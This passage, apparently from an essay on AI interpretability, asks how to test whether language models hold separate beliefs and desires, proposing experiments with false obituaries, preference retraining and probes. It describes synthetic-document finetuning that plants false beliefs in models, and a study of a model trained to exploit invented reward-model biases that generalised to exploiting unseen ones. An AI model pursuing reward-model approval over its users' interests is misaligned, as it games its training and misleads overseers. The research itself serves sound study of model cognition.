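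Accuracy, as a standard for belief, has no direct counterpart for desire, because a desire is not mistaken when the world fails to satisfy it. The closest equivalent is Smith's description of desire as a state that persists despite a mismatch with the world and disposes the system to remove that mismatch. As in Hume's example of the fruit, a desire may disappear when the system loses the belief it rested on, and this should not count as failing to fit Smith's description.

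For desires, coherence would apply mainly to rankings. People can have conflicting desires, so a conflict is no sign that we have misread the state. But the state should not change when we describe the same outcome in different words. We also can't combine desires the way we combine credences. Someone who is certain of A and certain of B should be certain of both together, but a guest who would like the fish and would like the steak may not want both.

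Uniformity would require a model to represent wanting a proof to be correct and wanting a guest to be comfortable in similar ways. This may be too strict for desire, since Herrmann and Levinstein defend uniformity for belief partly because it makes beliefs easier to find. The use requirement seems essential for desire, but showing that a model uses its beliefs doesn't show what it wants. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, true beliefs help both a person who wants to tell the truth and a person who wants to deceive. A test for desire should therefore hold the model's beliefs fixed, change the internal state thought to be the desire, and check whether the model pursues something else. It should then change the model's beliefs about how to achieve a result and check whether the model takes a new route to the same result.

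A probe meant to detect a model's desires might instead detect its representation of what the user wants or what most people would approve of, since either could predict a helpful model's choices very well. To tell them apart, we need cases in which the user wants one thing and the model's supposed desire favours another.

Friedman and Duede mention a list by the philosopher Timothy Schroeder that resembles Sinhababu's richer notion of desire but also includes believing that the outcome is good. A system has a desire if it meets enough of the items on the list, but a system whose beliefs and desires were a single state could still meet several of them. For the Humean theory, whether beliefs and desires can exist without each other matters more than how many of these features they have.

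### Changing a fact, then changing a preference

The most direct test would change the belief and the desire one at a time and check whether the other stays the same. The devaluation test changes only the value of an outcome, and the edits to the maze runner changed a signal that could have been either a belief or a desire. A better experiment would start from states that researchers had already measured separately.

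Suppose a chat model declines 90 percent of requests to imitate a poet when it is certain she is alive, and 10 percent when it is certain she is dead. For a group of living poets, it gives an average probability of 95 percent that they are alive. If its refusal rate rises linearly with this probability, it should decline 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 10 = 86 percent of the time.

Researchers could then train one copy of the model on false obituaries of these poets, taking care that no document mentions imitation. They could reward a second copy for imitating living poets, using different poets in the training. If the model has a separate belief and desire, the results might look like this:

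| | Probability that the poets are alive | Requests declined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 95% | 86% |
| After the false obituaries | 10% | 18% |
| After the change of preference | 95% | 10% |

The first copy should still decline to imitate other living poets and give the same answer as before when asked to compare imitating the living with imitating the dead. The second copy should still correctly identify who is alive, in bets and biographies as well as in direct answers. If a single state both represents a poet as living and keeps the model from imitating her, the reward training should also lower the model's confidence that she is alive.

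Both changes are necessary. Engineers might be able to change some of MuZero's predictions without changing what it pursues, but not the other way round. The researchers would also need a third copy trained on unrelated documents, because any retraining can disturb a model's answers. They might fail to separate the two states because their training method was clumsy. Training could also create the separation it was meant to reveal, as with the maze runner, so researchers should try to get the same result by editing the model's internal numbers while it runs.

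This experiment would not settle whether the model wants to avoid imitating living poets or only conforms to an expectation about how assistants behave. To test this, researchers could train a fourth copy on documents that describe AI assistants everywhere imitating living poets. This training should make refusals rarer only if the expectation explains them.

Researchers can often make a language model treat a false claim as true. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2025), Wang and colleagues had a language model write many documents that took a false claim for granted, then trained another model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model used such a claim in estimates several steps removed from it, whether it kept to the claim when challenged, and whether probes found the claim represented like ordinary knowledge. Stating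 the claim in a prompt or editing a few of the model's weights did not work well by these standards. Training on documents often did, though claims that contradicted basic knowledge remained fragile.

These studies measure how well a model adopts a fact, but the experiment also requires measuring the model's preferences before and after. Smolin and Wilder's 16 questions would test the belief better than a direct question. Mazeika and colleagues have started on the other half of the experiment by training a model to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of citizens. To complete that half, someone would have to ask the model the same factual questions before and after the training.

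*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, comes closest to a combined test. They trained a model on documents about 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, and it went on to exploit the other five as well. We would expect this if the model had acquired a general desire to please reward models and combined it with its beliefs about what they like, but also if the documents and the training had taught it to expect that systems like it exploit every such bias. To tell which, researchers could give the model convincing evidence that one of the five biases, such as the liking for chocolate, had disappeared, while telling it that other models still acted on that bias. A model that wanted to please reward models should then stop putting chocolate in its recipes,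 while one that only followed the expectation should continue.
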